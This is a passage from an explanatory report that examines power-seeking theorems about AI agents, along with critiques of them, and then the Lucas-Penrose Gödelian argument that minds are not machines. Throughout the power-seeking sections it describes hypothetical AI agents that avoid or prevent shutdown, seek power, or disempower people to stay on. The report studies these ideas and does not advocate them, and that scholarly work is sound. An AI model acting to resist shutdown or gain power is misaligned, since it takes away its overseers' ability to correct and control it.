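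The theorem's prediction also depends on whether a change of setting redirects the player's first move or the situation it eventually reaches. Suppose the player has five possible first moves and will die unless it goes down the ladder. If the procedure maximises a reward attached to the first move, and the five rewards are all different, it chooses a fatal move in four fifths of all orders of those rewards. If it maximises a reward attached to the situation it eventually reaches, most orders favour going down the ladder, because a living player can reach many more situations. Anyone applying the theorem to a real system therefore has to establish which case the system resembles.

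### Goals consistent with training

The 2021 and 2022 theorems count possible settings but do not describe how training selects among them. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) added a simple model of training. The model assumes that the agent learns a goal, represented as a reward function that may differ from the one the developers used. The *training-compatible goal set* contains every reward function for which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal.

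They illustrate this with CoinRun, a game in which an agent earned its reward by reaching a coin that, during training, was always at the end of the level. "Reach the coin" and "reach the end" both fit the training. When researchers moved the coin elsewhere, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

The theorem concerns an agent in a new situation from which it can't reach any state it visited in training. One of its actions is certain to shut it down. All rewards are zero or positive. The agent collects the reward for shutdown only once, but it can return to some other states repeatedly. If the discount factor γ is high enough, discounted visits to such a state add up to more than one. Suppose this is true of n states. Swapping the shutdown reward with the reward of any of these states turns a goal that favours shutdown into one that favours staying on. By the 2022 theorem, each orbit then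 contains at least n times as many goals that favour staying on as goals that favour shutdown. When n is 9, at least 90% of the goals in each orbit favour staying on, leaving ties aside.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that rewards are positive. Suppose the same robot, with γ = 0.9, collects the reward for shutdown only once. Staying in a room from the next step onwards is then weighted ten times as heavily as shutting down. With rewards of 3, 2 and 1, shutdown yields at most 3 and the better room yields at least 20, so the robot stays on in all six orders. With rewards of −3, −2 and −1, shutdown yields at least −3 and the better room yields at most −10, so the robot shuts down in all six. In the 2021 model, the sign of the rewards made no difference because an agent that had shut down kept collecting a reward forever.

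Krakovna and Kramar assume that training draws the agent's goal uniformly from the training-compatible set, which lets them convert a share of goals into a probability. A uniform draw also requires a limit on the size of rewards, since no distribution spreads probability evenly over an unlimited range. Their argument also requires that rearranging the rewards of unvisited states keeps a goal within the set. They assume it does because those rewards never came up in training. This reasoning holds as long as no action available in training led to an unvisited state.

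Under these assumptions, the agent's training gives no information about which unvisited states it will value. Even if developers trained it to switch off on request in a million situations, its goal in the next new one would still be drawn uniformly at random. The no-free-lunch theorems rest on the same kind of assumption. Agents do sometimes learn the wrong goal, as in CoinRun, but that agent generalised consistently rather than at random.

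The three papers' assumptions compare as follows.

| Result | The agent | The situation | What counts equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turner and colleagues | Follows an optimal policy for rewards attached to states | Finite and fully observed; the larger set of options contains a copy of the smaller | All rearrangements of the rewards |
| Turner and Tadepalli | Uses a decision procedure that is retargetable between the two sets of outcomes | Any in which suitable rearrangements exist | All permitted rearrangements of the setting |
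| Krakovna and Kramar | Has learned a goal in training and acts optimally for it | Finite; new and cut off from the training states; rewards not negative; high γ | All goals consistent with training |

### Newer theorems

Most later work builds on the 2021 model. Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024), in *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents*, ask whether an agent that shuts down will still do so after a small change to its environment. Suppose every policy within some margin of optimal shuts down in fewer than N steps on average. In a sufficiently similar environment, every policy within half that margin then shuts down in fewer than N + 1 steps, provided the agent does not "play dead". An agent plays dead if it enters a state that closely resembles shutdown but that it can leave. Without this condition, an arbitrarily small change can produce an agent that never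 shuts down.

A 2024 theorem by Elliott Thornley concerns when an agent will interfere with its shutdown button. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, sets out the theorem's six assumptions, which include that the agent has transitive preferences, reasons backwards from later choices, and does not care about interfering with the button for its own sake. If such an agent prefers what it expects with the button unpressed to what it expects with the button pressed, it will reliably try to prevent the button from being pressed. If it has the opposite preference, it will press the button itself. The theorem does not involve counting goals, and it leaves open which preference an AI will have.

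In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow finds that agents with randomly selected desires favour choices that leave less to chance and choices that preserve their desires. They also have some bias towards keeping options open, but Gallow does not conclude that they seek power.

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) contains the most general results and drops the assumption that a goal is a sum of rewards. The agent faces a finite tree of choices and chance events and maximises the expected value of a randomly generated utility function over final outcomes. The random process must treat all outcomes alike, rule out no utility function, and give zero probability to complete indifference. One position gives the agent more power than another if it allows every lottery the other allows, and others too. Tarsney proves that the agent is then more likely to choose the more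 powerful position. If that position expands the available lotteries in every direction, the agent chooses it with probability 1.

Real options are rarely ordered so neatly, since most choices close off some possibilities. Tarsney also proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict which one such an agent is more likely to choose. Suppose a traveller will go to Cardiff, Bangkok or Amsterdam. One travel agency lets her rule out a city and tosses a coin between the other two. Another lets her pick a favourite, which she gets with a probability of 3/5, with a 1/5 chance of each of the others. If two cities would delight her and one would be worthless to her, she should use the first agency, because ruling out the worthless city guarantees her one she likes, while picking a favourite gives her only a 4/5 chance. If only one city would delight her, she should use the second,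 which gives her a 3/5 chance of it instead of 1/2. Both cases are possible if we don't know which cities she likes, so we can't infer which agency she will prefer.

The exception is an agent that could gain absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Every expected-utility maximiser ranks absolute power at least as high as any other position, and finds nearly absolute power nearly as attractive. If AI systems have to operate among many rivals, where seeking power has serious drawbacks and never brings near-total control, Tarsney thinks the results may predict relatively little. Having power in this sense also need not reduce anyone else's power. If friends ordering a pizza would each go along with whatever toppings anyone suggested, every one of them has absolute power over the pizza.

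## How the power-seeking theorems have been read

None of the power-seeking theorems shows that capable AI will seek power over people, although some readers think they do. To reach that conclusion from the 2021 paper by Turner and colleagues, a reader has to add four premises.

| The theorems concern | The strong reading concerns | Missing premise |
|---|---|---|
| Policies that are optimal for a reward function | Systems that developers have trained | Trained systems pursue goals much as an optimal policy would |
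| Most rearrangements of the rewards | The goals that AI systems are likely to have | Training does not favour the exceptions |
| POWER, the average value attainable from a state | Power over people | An agent that gains POWER takes power away from people |
| Avoiding a shutdown state | Catastrophe | An AI that avoids shutdown would overpower whoever might switch it off |

All four premises may be true. Later theorems weaken the first two. Turner and Tadepalli require a decision procedure only to be retargetable, not necessarily optimal. Krakovna and Kramar count only goals that fit the agent's training, although they assume that all of those goals are equally likely. Neither paper proves anything about power over people or about catastrophe.

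Turner and colleagues pointed out several of the gaps themselves. In the June 2021 version of their paper, they noted that developers usually try to specify a good reward function. They added that they did not yet formally understand when agents that seek POWER would disempower others. They closed by cautioning that their results "do not mathematically *prove* that hypothetical superintelligent AI agents will seek power". They also wrote that the results suggest optimal policies in real-world environments would tend to seek real-world power, and conjectured that such policies would accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. They presented both claims as going beyond the proofs. But many readers see only the title and the abstract, where Turner and colleagues wrote that one should expect optimal policies to seek power in environments with the right symmetries.

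### Two published summaries

Rose Hadshar's *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) reports "formal proofs that the instrumental convergence thesis holds for various kinds of AI systems". But the theorems are about decision procedures in mathematical environments, and applying them to AI systems requires a further premise connecting the two. Bostrom's version of the thesis also includes a prediction that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue the same means, which no one has proved.

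Hadshar then summarises the theorems one by one. The summary of the 2021 result is close to what was proved. It includes the words "most reward functions" and names the mathematical setting, but leaves out the symmetry condition. The summary of Krakovna and Kramar is much looser. Hadshar credits them with showing that agents which learn a goal are likely to engage in power-seeking, but their theorem concerns only shutdown and depends on strong assumptions, such as rewards that are never negative.

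These summaries matter because Hadshar's assessment of power-seeking relies heavily on the proofs. Hadshar found no convincing real-world examples as of 2023, only demonstrations in toy environments, but rated the formal and theoretical case as relatively strong. Overall, though, Hadshar judged the evidence concerning but inconclusive. Krakovna, who was interviewed for the review, was also more guarded than the summary of her theorem. She said that the theory would make the argument more convincing once systems were goal-directed, but that nobody knew how goal-directed they would become.

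*The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026), which argues that an agent with a settled goal has reason to make human intervention less likely, summarizes the theorems more carefully. Clark tells readers to "note the quantifier", because the 2021 theorem is about most reward functions, not all, under symmetry assumptions. A few lines later, Clark writes that power-seeking is not a hypothesis about future superintelligences, but is "proven or measured in the settings where proof and measurement are currently possible". Those settings are optimal policies under symmetric reward distributions, goals learned under Krakovna and Kramar's assumptions, and small simulated grid worlds. Clark adds that the paper claims no more than that.

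The passage as a whole is defensible. A symmetric distribution stays the same when the rewards are rearranged, so it is the only member of its orbit. For such a distribution, the theorem's special sense of "most" becomes an ordinary probability: the action that keeps more options open is at least as likely to be optimal as the other. But a symmetric distribution also makes the goal the developers wanted no more likely than any rearrangement of it. For the superintelligences that Clark mentions, power-seeking is still a hypothesis, and someone who quotes only "proven or measured" will give the opposite impression. Clark argues that a goal which takes time to achieve can fail if someone interrupts the agent, and cites the theorems only as a sign that such incentives are typical, so the argument does not depend on them.

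### The vase and the ghost

One critic was not satisfied with the printed caution and discussed it at length with Alexander Turner, the lead author, on an online forum. The critic advised against citing the paper as a formal proof of a core argument about AI alignment. The title could give that impression, and an influential sceptic had apparently read an earlier version as formalising the instrumental convergence thesis. The critic had also counted about 19 non-trivial definitions in the paper, and wanted a reasonably simple description of the environments the main claim covered.

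Much of the exchange was about Turner and colleagues' suggestion that a robot crossing a room would tend not to break a vase, because breaking it leaves the robot with fewer options. The critic objected that a robot whose rewards do not depend on the vase has no reason to avoid breaking it. Turner answered that a robot with an intact vase can do strictly more, since it can still break the vase later. The critic then argued that any reward function that favours an intact vase can be turned into one that favours a broken vase by swapping the rewards of each "intact" state and the matching "broken" state, so reward functions of the first kind cannot outnumber those of the second. Turner narrowed his claim to say that most agents will not break the vase *immediately*, though they may do so eventually. He thought that he and the critic were both making a correct point.

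A small example supports the critic's point. A robot carries a vase down a corridor in two steps and can drop it at either one. After the first step it is halfway along, and after the second it is at the far end, where it stays. The vase can be intact or broken at each place, which makes four states. These have the rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 in some order, and the robot cares about the distant future almost as much as the present. In 12 of the 24 possible orders, the far end is better with a broken vase, so the robot breaks it at one of the two steps. It does so at the first step only if being halfway is also better with a broken vase, which is true in just 6 orders. As the critic said, an intact vase has no advantage in the long run, but the robot keeps the vase intact at the first step in 18 of the 24 orders.

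The critic's other main example was Pac-Man. The paper's result that most reward functions favour avoiding immediate death depends on endings that the player can reach with certainty. A complete description of the game includes the ghosts' positions, so if one ghost moves at random, a player who survives can no longer be certain of reaching any particular ending. Relabelling states cannot turn a certain outcome into an uncertain one, so the options after surviving do not contain a copy of the option of dying, and the theorems do not apply.

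This condition can change the answer. Suppose the player can either die now or survive and aim for one of two other endings, reaching the chosen one with probability 0.8 and the other with probability 0.2. If the three endings are worth 3, 2 and 1 in some order, surviving is better in four of the six orders. When death is worth 2, for instance, surviving is worth 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 1 = 2.6 on average. But if the endings are worth 10, 9 and 0, a player whose death is worth 9 can get an average of only 0.8 × 10 = 8 by surviving, and dying is better in four of the six orders. With a random ghost, whether most goals favour survival depends on the sizes of the rewards as well as the number of endings the player can reach.

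The critic also described a car on a one-way street, which can wait at any point or drive on but can never go back. Waiting at the start keeps the most options open, but for most reward functions the best place to stop is further along, so the optimal policy drives on and gives up POWER. Turner replied that his theorem about long-run behaviour implies that the car will usually drive on from the start and usually stop before the end of the street. He said the theorem does not favour waiting in this example, because the car can reach the places ahead whether it waits or not. He agreed that the paper had not stated the relevant principle plainly and needed to.

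Turner was less accommodating about the general advice. He said it had been useful a year earlier, when the paper was very different, and that he still agreed with it but saw no need to repeat it. He said he had hedged his claims more carefully than most other work he could recall, and thought that at some point an author is hedging too much. He had a fair point about the caution on superintelligence, which was already in print. But a reader could not learn from a general caution that the theorems don't apply to a game with a randomly moving ghost. The critic wanted the hypotheses stated more clearly, which more hedging would not have done.

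### Turner's changes of mind

Turner was already revising his claims before the 2021 paper. He titled an early forum post "Seeking Power is Provably Instrumentally Convergent in MDPs" (MDPs are Markov decision processes). In December 2019 he published a correction, *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence*, after Rohin Shah and another researcher, Vanessa Kosoy, spotted a problem with his interpretation of the theorem.

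The correction uses an example that Shah suggested. A student can go to college, which leads to either of two careers, or to a trade school, which leads to a third. Trade-school graduates can still go to college, so trade school gives the student more power. But if each career is equally likely to be the best one, the student should go straight to college two times out of three. An agent that always headed for the most powerful position would often take a detour. Turner wrote that the theorem "wasn't as suggestive as I thought" and that he would soften the language of the earlier post. A rewrite a year later replaced "Provably" in the title with "Often". The correction concerned only what the proofs meant, since Turner knew of no error in them.

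Turner later came to doubt the connection between optimal policies and trained systems. In reinforcement learning, the reward determines how strongly each piece of experience changes the network. This doesn't mean that the trained network seeks reward, or that it behaves like the optimal policy for the reward function its developers used. Turner concluded that the 2021 paper had strongly encouraged these mistaken inferences, and he added disclaimers to it. He thought the 2022 sequel was better for explaining concerns about power-seeking to other researchers, because it does not rely on optimal policies and has some chance of applying to realistic training. Years earlier, another researcher had told him that thinking about optimal policies was misguided, and Turner had defended it as a simplified first step. He later wrote that his work had much less impact because he hadn't listened.

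In 2024 he went further, writing that the idea of reward-maximising AI had led him to misdirect thousands of hours into proving power-seeking theorems. He also called himself an expert on irrelevant counting arguments, having written two papers on them. By then he had a reason to distrust such counts. Researchers had trained a neural network to add numbers of up to four digits, using 992 of the 100 million possible pairs. Almost every function that gives the right answers for those 992 pairs fails on the rest, and the share that gets even half of the other sums right is too small for standard high-precision software to calculate. Counting the functions that fit the training data would therefore have predicted failure with near certainty, yet trained networks do learn to add pairs they have not seen.

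The addition example is good evidence against inferring "probably" from "most" without studying how training selects among the possibilities. It does not show which goals a trained system will have. Turner's regret does not make his theorems false or useless. He still thought they were informative about agents that choose plans by their results, such as how many diamonds each plan would produce.

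### Thorstad's objections

David Thorstad has made the most systematic case against using these theorems in arguments about catastrophe. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, separates three claims that writers tend to run together:

- Power would help agents achieve a wide range of goals.
- A wide range of agents would be likely to pursue power.
- They would pursue it to a degree that, if they succeeded, would permanently disempower humanity.

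Thorstad points out that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. An argument for catastrophe needs the claim about disempowering humanity, which is much stronger than the other two.

Thorstad's 2026 paper, *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, makes three objections to the 2021 theorems. He calls the first *premise shifting*. The theorems are about avoiding shutdown. In the usual argument, Thorstad says, that explains why people could not simply switch off an AI that was already trying to disempower them, but not why the AI would try. He is right about what the proofs show, but avoiding shutdown can also give an AI a reason to disempower people if it has some harmless goal, they intend to switch it off, and it can prevent this only by taking control from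 them. Thorstad accepts that the argument would work if disempowering humanity were necessary to prevent shutdown. Whether it is necessary depends on the AI's situation and on what else it values, and the theorems do not settle either.

The second objection replaces the off state with Dreamland, a network of harmless activities, such as counting sheep, that the theorem favours. Thorstad presents defenders with a dilemma. If they accept that most AI systems would go to Dreamland and stay, telling the systems about Dreamland is an easy fix for the threat. If they say that a sophisticated agent would see how similar all of Dreamland's states are and value them equally, they have given up the counting that made shutdown look unattractive.

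Dreamland does not offer a real fix. An AI that wants to deliver coffee does not care which sheep it counts, so a million ways to count sheep will not tempt it away from the coffee. They would tempt only an agent whose goals distinguished between those million states as sharply as between states of the outside world. But anyone who gives this reply has given up the argument from counting states. A defender can still say that an agent that cares about the outside world will usually find more to want there than in the off state. That is a plausible claim about which differences matter to an agent, but it needs a separate argument because the theorem treats all states alike.

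The third objection is that rearrangements of an agent's values are "motivationally inert", meaning that they reveal little about what the agent will do. Thorstad assigns a value of 1 to helping an old lady across the street and −100 to robbing her. If the two values were swapped, he would rather rob her, but he could not easily have turned out that way. He then adds blackmailing her (−150) and murdering her (−500). Helping is now the best option in only 6 of the 24 rearrangements, but he is hardly more likely to commit a crime than before.

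This objection succeeds against anyone who treats a share of rearrangements as a probability, but it does not show that AI systems will have good values. Thorstad's example begins with a person whose upbringing worked, and people who worry about AI doubt that training will work as well. In one of the training failures he discusses, researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys, and it came to value collecting keys. Where keys were plentiful, it gathered them and ignored the chests. The agent had learned to value something that went along with success in training, not a random rearrangement of the intended values. Predicting an error like that takes knowledge of the training, which a count of rearrangements does not provide.

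Thorstad thinks that such failures will become rarer and milder as systems grow more capable. As an illustration, he asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to imagine being a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible. It refused to consider giving everyone tumours to speed up the research. This is weak evidence about what a system would do, because the model might only be repeating things from its training data. For the same reason, Hadshar had declined to count language models' statements that they wanted power as real power-seeking.

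Three further objections appear only in the 2024 paper's list. The first, *designer neutrality*, is that the theorems assume almost nothing about the people who build AI, and so show at most that those people need to use some judgement. The second is that many of the theorems are about agents without much moral understanding or motivation, which leaves open how more moral agents would behave. The third is that the modelled agents are wise enough to overpower humanity but too simple to appreciate reasons against doing so. Here Thorstad distinguishes between what training rewards and what the trained system tries to achieve. Turner had come to draw the same distinction, so the theorems' lead author and their main philosophical critic largely agree about the step from optimal policies to trained systems.

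### Tarsney and Gallow

Tarsney thinks Thorstad and Gallow have shown that convergent power-seeking lacks support, not that it is wrong. With his 2025 theorems, he aims to provide some of that support. He concludes that the claim contains "at least an element of truth" but may be of limited use for prediction.

Survival is a good example of the element of truth. In Tarsney's framework, a destroyed agent has only one lottery left, whatever happens without it. If a surviving agent could get the same lottery by doing nothing, survival offers everything that destruction does, and usually more. This holds even with chance events, such as a randomly moving ghost in Pac-Man. In the Pac-Man example with rewards of 10, 9 and 0, dying could be the better choice only because surviving meant giving up the guaranteed 9. If the player could survive and still collect the 9 later, surviving would never be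 worse. Similarly, free information never reduces an agent's options, because the agent can always ignore what it learns.

The argument about survival depends on the idealisation that an agent can stay alive and leave the world exactly as it would have been otherwise. This is impossible for an agent that cares whether it exists, or whose mere presence affects other people. Gallow's "Instrumental Divergence" gives survival less support. According to a passage that Clark quotes, we should not think an agent with randomly selected desires is more likely than not to make choices that promote its own survival.

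Gallow also objects that some definitions of power make its usefulness trivial. If power is the ability to pursue your ends effectively without giving anything up, then of course it is useful whatever your ends are. Tarsney replies that his simplest results are elementary but still substantive, because they imply that an agent may give something up or run a risk to get into a more powerful position. That prediction could be tested by offering an agent such a choice. But it is about ranges of available lotteries, and connecting it to control over people takes further argument. Gallow doubts that a preference for keeping options open would provide the connection. Thorstad reports Gallow's argument that disempowering humanity might close off options by leaving the agent with fewer others to interact with.

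An agent might also have an intrinsic dislike of seeking power, as many people do. Tarsney acknowledges that if such aversions are possible, no theorem can guarantee that an agent will choose power. He expects that the balance could still favor power, because someone who knows nothing about an agent's preferences has no reason to think an aversion to power more likely than an attraction to it. That reasoning does not apply to developers who deliberately train a system to dislike taking control, because they know something about its preferences, even if they cannot be sure the training worked.

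Tarsney thinks that exact probabilities in a sense do not matter when the stakes are so high, since a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would tend to seek power would be more than enough to worry about. His theorems do not establish that probability for any real system, because they assume a randomly generated utility function. He says he has given no argument that actual AI agents will have random or nearly random goals, and that their values might predictably make them disinclined to seek power.

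## Gödel's theorem and the argument that minds are not machines

Philosophers used a theorem to argue that no machine could match the human mind long before anyone used theorems to argue that AI would seek power. The theorem, which Kurt Gödel published in 1931, concerns the limits of what anyone can prove from a fixed set of axioms. In *Minds, Machines and Goedel* (1961), the Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas argued that it shows minds are not machines, and the physicist Roger Penrose defended related arguments in 1989 and 1994. Gödel himself claimed to have established something weaker.

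### The incompleteness theorem

A *formal system* is a set of axioms together with rules for deriving further sentences from them. It is *complete* if, for every sentence in its language, it proves either that sentence or its negation. The first incompleteness theorem, in the form J. Barkley Rosser gave it a few years after Gödel, states that a formal system is incomplete if it meets three hypotheses:

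- It is *consistent*, meaning that it never proves both a sentence and its negation.
- It is *effectively axiomatised*, meaning that a mechanical procedure can check whether any given series of sentences is a proof.
- It contains enough arithmetic, roughly the basic rules for adding and multiplying whole numbers.

Gödel's theorem applies only to systems that are consistent, contain enough arithmetic, and have axioms that a mechanical procedure can recognise. An inconsistent system proves every sentence, so it is trivially complete. Euclidean geometry has a complete set of axioms, but they don't contain enough arithmetic. Taking every truth of arithmetic as an axiom also gives a complete system, but no mechanical procedure could recognise its axioms.

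Gödel gave every sentence and proof a code number, which turned statements about proofs into statements about numbers. He then constructed a sentence, usually called G, that says "no number is the code of a proof of the sentence with code g", where g is the code of G itself. In effect, G means "this system does not prove G". Suppose the system did prove G. Some number would then be the code of that proof, and the system could prove this by calculation. It would then also prove the negation of G, so it would be inconsistent. A consistent system therefore does not prove G, so G is true.

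In *Penrose's Gödelian Argument* (1995), the logician Solomon Feferman explains that this half of the proof needs only consistency. To show that the system does not prove the negation of G either, Gödel assumed *omega-consistency*. A system is omega-consistent if it never proves that some natural number has a property while also proving that 0 lacks it, that 1 lacks it, and so on for every natural number. Rosser avoided this assumption by using a different sentence in place of G.

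The reasoning about G is elementary enough to carry out inside the system, so the system can prove the conditional "if this system is consistent, then G". If it could also prove its own consistency, it could prove G, which it cannot do if it is consistent. This gives Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency.

Both theorems are about proof within one system. In *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I* (2018), the philosopher Peter Koellner describes how a stronger system can prove the consistency of the standard axioms of arithmetic. A still stronger one can prove the consistency of that system, and so on without end.

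### Lucas's argument

Alan Turing (1950) discussed an argument of this kind, which he called "the mathematical objection". He preferred his own similar result about digital computers with unlimited memory. An interrogator describes a machine to the computer and asks whether that machine will ever answer "yes" to any question. If the machine described is related to the computer in a certain way, the computer will answer wrongly or not at all. Turing replied that people had only stated, without proof, that the human intellect has no such limits. He added that catching out one machine is a "petty triumph", since other machines might be cleverer than the person who caught it.

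Lucas tried to turn the objection into a proof. His argument has four steps:

1. Every machine corresponds to a formal system. It has finitely many kinds of operation and starting assumptions, so we can write them down as rules and axioms. The sentences it can produce as true are the theorems.
2. If the machine is consistent and can do arithmetic, there is a Gödel sentence that it cannot produce as true.
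3. We can see that this sentence is true.
4. We can therefore do something the machine cannot, so we are not that machine. The same argument works against any other machine.

An engineer might build a second machine that has the missing sentence as an axiom, or one that keeps adding such sentences automatically. Lucas replied that either would be a new machine with a new Gödel sentence. He also had a good answer to Turing's remark about petty triumphs. He was arguing that minds are different from machines, not better, and one difference from each machine is enough to show that we are none of them. But that answer doesn't address Turing's first point, because the third step of the argument still assumes that people escape the limit.

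Lucas also ruled out less AI than readers will think if they take "machine" in its ordinary sense, as anything people manufacture. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem*, if he is right then nobody can build a machine with the same cognitive abilities as humans, even in principle. But Lucas allowed that a sufficiently complex artefact might begin to have a mind of its own. He would no longer call it a machine, because knowing its parts and their initial state would not be enough to determine what it could do. This exception would not cover a program running on an ordinary digital computer, however large, since such a program still follows definite rules.

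### What we would have to know

Gödel's reasoning shows only that a given machine's Gödel sentence is true if the machine's system is consistent, and the machine can prove that conditional too. To get any further than the machine, we would have to know that its system is consistent. Lucas conceded that there is no absolute proof of consistency, but he thought it reasonable for a mind to assert its own consistency on informal grounds.

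The philosopher Hilary Putnam had made the objection in 1960. Let T be the machine's system and U its Gödel sentence. I can see that if T is consistent, U is true, but it does not follow that if T is consistent, I can see that U is true. Similarly, if I have bet on heads and the coin is still under a cup, I know that I have won if it landed heads, but even if it did, I don't yet know that I have won.

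Putnam also suggested that people might be inconsistent machines, to which the theorem would not apply. Lucas answered that an inconsistent system proves everything, whereas people refuse to assert just anything and withdraw a claim when they find it contradicts another. This behavior shows that people try to be consistent, but not that they succeed. Lucas acknowledged that informal set theory seemed to be plain common sense until logicians found a contradiction in it.

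Even if I know that I am consistent, I can't infer that a particular program is consistent unless I know how it relates to me. Paul Benacerraf (2003), in *God, the Devil, and Gödel*, a paper he first published in 1967, worked out exactly what Lucas needs. Take some machine and make three assumptions about it:

- I can prove that it is able to do basic arithmetic.
- I can prove that everything it proves follows from things I can prove.
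- It can prove everything I can.

I can prove only truths, so the second assumption lets me prove that the machine is consistent. The third implies that the machine can prove this too. But a consistent machine that can do arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, so the three assumptions cannot all be true. Lucas rejects the third. Benacerraf pointed out that one of the others might be false instead. I might be a machine whose program is so complicated that I cannot find out what it is, or cannot recognise it as mine when someone shows it to me.

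Benacerraf also found Lucas's argument unclear about what it means to prove something. Neither the machine nor Lucas can derive the machine's Gödel sentence from the machine's axioms. If "prove" includes becoming convinced by informal reasoning, Gödel's theorem does not obviously stop a machine from doing that too. An argument that uses the technical sense for the machine and the ordinary sense for the person compares two different abilities. More generally, Benacerraf held that a philosophical conclusion from Gödel's theorem always needs a philosophical premise, which this report calls a bridging premise.

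In *Satan stultified*, a reply first published in 1968, Lucas (2003) accepted this general point but said that Benacerraf had misunderstood the form of his argument, which he meant as a debate with a mechanist. The mechanist has to name the machine that Lucas supposedly is, and Lucas then asks whether that machine is consistent. If the mechanist says no, the machine cannot be Lucas, who is consistent. If the mechanist says yes, Lucas can assert the machine's Gödel sentence, which the machine cannot prove. In Lucas's view, a mechanist who refuses to name a machine has made a claim with no content.

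This may well defeat any opponent who names a machine, provided Lucas is right about his own consistency, but it does not show that he is not a machine. Nobody can give an example of a fact that has never been mentioned, because giving the example mentions the fact, yet there are countless such facts. Similarly, the claim that Lucas is some machine is meaningful even if nobody can correctly tell him which one.

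Lucas also accused Benacerraf of a kind of omega-inconsistency, for claiming that some program represents him when there is an argument against each particular program. But each of those arguments needs the premise that the program is consistent, which Lucas gets from the mechanist in the debate. If Lucas's program is number 4,812 on some list and nobody tells him so, he may have no way of knowing that program 4,812 is consistent, and so no argument against it. Lucas changes the quantifier when he moves from "there is no machine that I can know to be me", which the argument supports, to "there is no machine that is me".

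### Penrose's second argument

In *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), Penrose started from a more careful claim, that mathematicians do not discover truths by following a procedure they can know to be sound, meaning that it proves only truths. He then argued that we could always recognise our own system as sound, since its axioms would be obviously true and its rules obviously valid. The philosopher David Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, answered that the system might be a simulation of a whole brain. Logicians can convert any such program into axioms and rules, but the rules may be as complicated as the program, and we could not tell whether they were valid.

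Penrose's book also contains a second argument, which Chalmers thought much better and most commentators had missed. It develops an idea from Lucas's reply, that one can take the mechanist's side oneself and see what follows. In Chalmers's simplified version it goes like this:

1. Suppose that I am the formal system F, and consider what I could know given that supposition.
2. I know that I am sound, so I know that F is sound. I also know that F′ is sound, where F′ is F with the extra axiom "I am F".
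3. I therefore know that the Gödel sentence of F′ is true.
4. F′ cannot prove that sentence.
5. But F with the knowledge that it is F is just what I am supposed to be, so I am equivalent to F′. This is a contradiction.

I don't need to check that F is sound, because its soundness follows from mine. Strictly, as Chalmers notes, the argument shows only that I cannot *know* that I am F. That would still be striking, since it would seem to rule out discovering our own program by studying the brain.

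Chalmers located the fault in the assumption that we know we are sound, or even consistent. He credits Daryl McCullough with suggesting the main argument, which derives a contradiction from that assumption without supposing that the thinker is a machine. Consider a thinker who can do arithmetic, follows simple logic and is aware of its own beliefs. Gödel's method produces a sentence that amounts to "I do not believe this sentence". If the thinker believed the sentence, it would also believe that it believed it, and these two beliefs contradict each other. A consistent thinker therefore does not believe the sentence, which means the sentence is true. The thinker can follow this reasoning, so if it is certain that it is consistent, it will conclude that the sentence is true and believe it, which makes it inconsistent.

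Penrose blamed the wrong assumption, because even a mind that was not a machine would run into the same contradiction if it were certain of its own consistency. This also undermines Lucas's argument, which relied on that certainty.

Feferman found many technical errors in Penrose's treatment of the theorem. For example, Penrose wrongly claimed that a consistent system always stays consistent when its Gödel sentence is added as an axiom. A counterexample is the system made up of the standard axioms of arithmetic and the further axiom "the standard axioms are inconsistent". If the standard axioms are consistent, so is this new system, by the second incompleteness theorem. But the new system's Gödel sentence is equivalent to the statement that the new system is consistent, which implies that the standard axioms are consistent. The Gödel sentence therefore contradicts the further axiom. Feferman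 did not think that correcting such errors would affect Penrose's main case. Feferman considered a computational model of the mind extremely implausible, but said that Penrose's argument did nothing to strengthen that view.

Later attempts to make the second argument rigorous have not established its conclusion. Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II*, formalised it in a natural theory of truth and provability and found it invalid there. *Penrose New Argument and Paradox* reports that no consistent theory allows a straightforward formalisation. It also finds a reasonable theory in which Penrose's overall strategy works, but only by relying on what the paper calls a pathological feature.

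*Gödel, Mechanism, Paradox*, a 2025 blog post by the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, raises a related difficulty for Lucas's original argument. It uses a sentence that amounts to "I do not know this sentence". If I knew it, it would be true, so I would not know it. I therefore do not know it, which is what the sentence says, so I have proved it. I should now know it, but I have just shown that I can't. This contradiction arises whether or not I am a machine. Schwarz writes that the easiest way out is to deny that I can come to know the sentence by following its proof, but Lucas's argument relies on essentially the assumption being denied. Schwarz himself thinks that our concepts of mathematical knowledge and belief are subtly inconsistent, so no serious philosophical argument can rest on them. When a commenter suggested in 2026 that the sentence might be too long for a human to grasp, Schwarz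 replied that the paradox would return for a cleverer being.

### Gödel's disjunction

Gödel gave his own view in a lecture to the American Mathematical Society on 26 December 1951. The lecture was not published until 1995, according to *The Ethics of Logic*. In it he concluded that either the human mind infinitely surpasses any finite machine, even within pure mathematics, or some mathematical problems cannot be solved by any proof the human mind can conceive, or both.

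The argument begins by supposing that the sentences the mind can prove are exactly the theorems of some machine. The mind proves only truths, so the machine is consistent. By the incompleteness theorem, there is a true sentence the machine cannot prove, so the mind cannot prove it either. Gödel believed that the mind surpasses every machine and can solve every problem, but he did not think he could prove either claim.

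"The mind" here is an idealisation that makes no mistakes and never runs out of time. Koellner points out that most truths of logic are too long for any real person to comprehend. A real person proves only finitely many sentences in a lifetime, and a simple program could print them all. Anyone who applies the disjunction to actual mathematicians is therefore applying a claim about an idealised mind to real people. The logician George Boolos, whom Feferman quotes, saw a further gap between a theorem about what machines can print and a claim about minds, because it is not obvious what it means to say that a mind is a finite machine, or how a machine would represent one.

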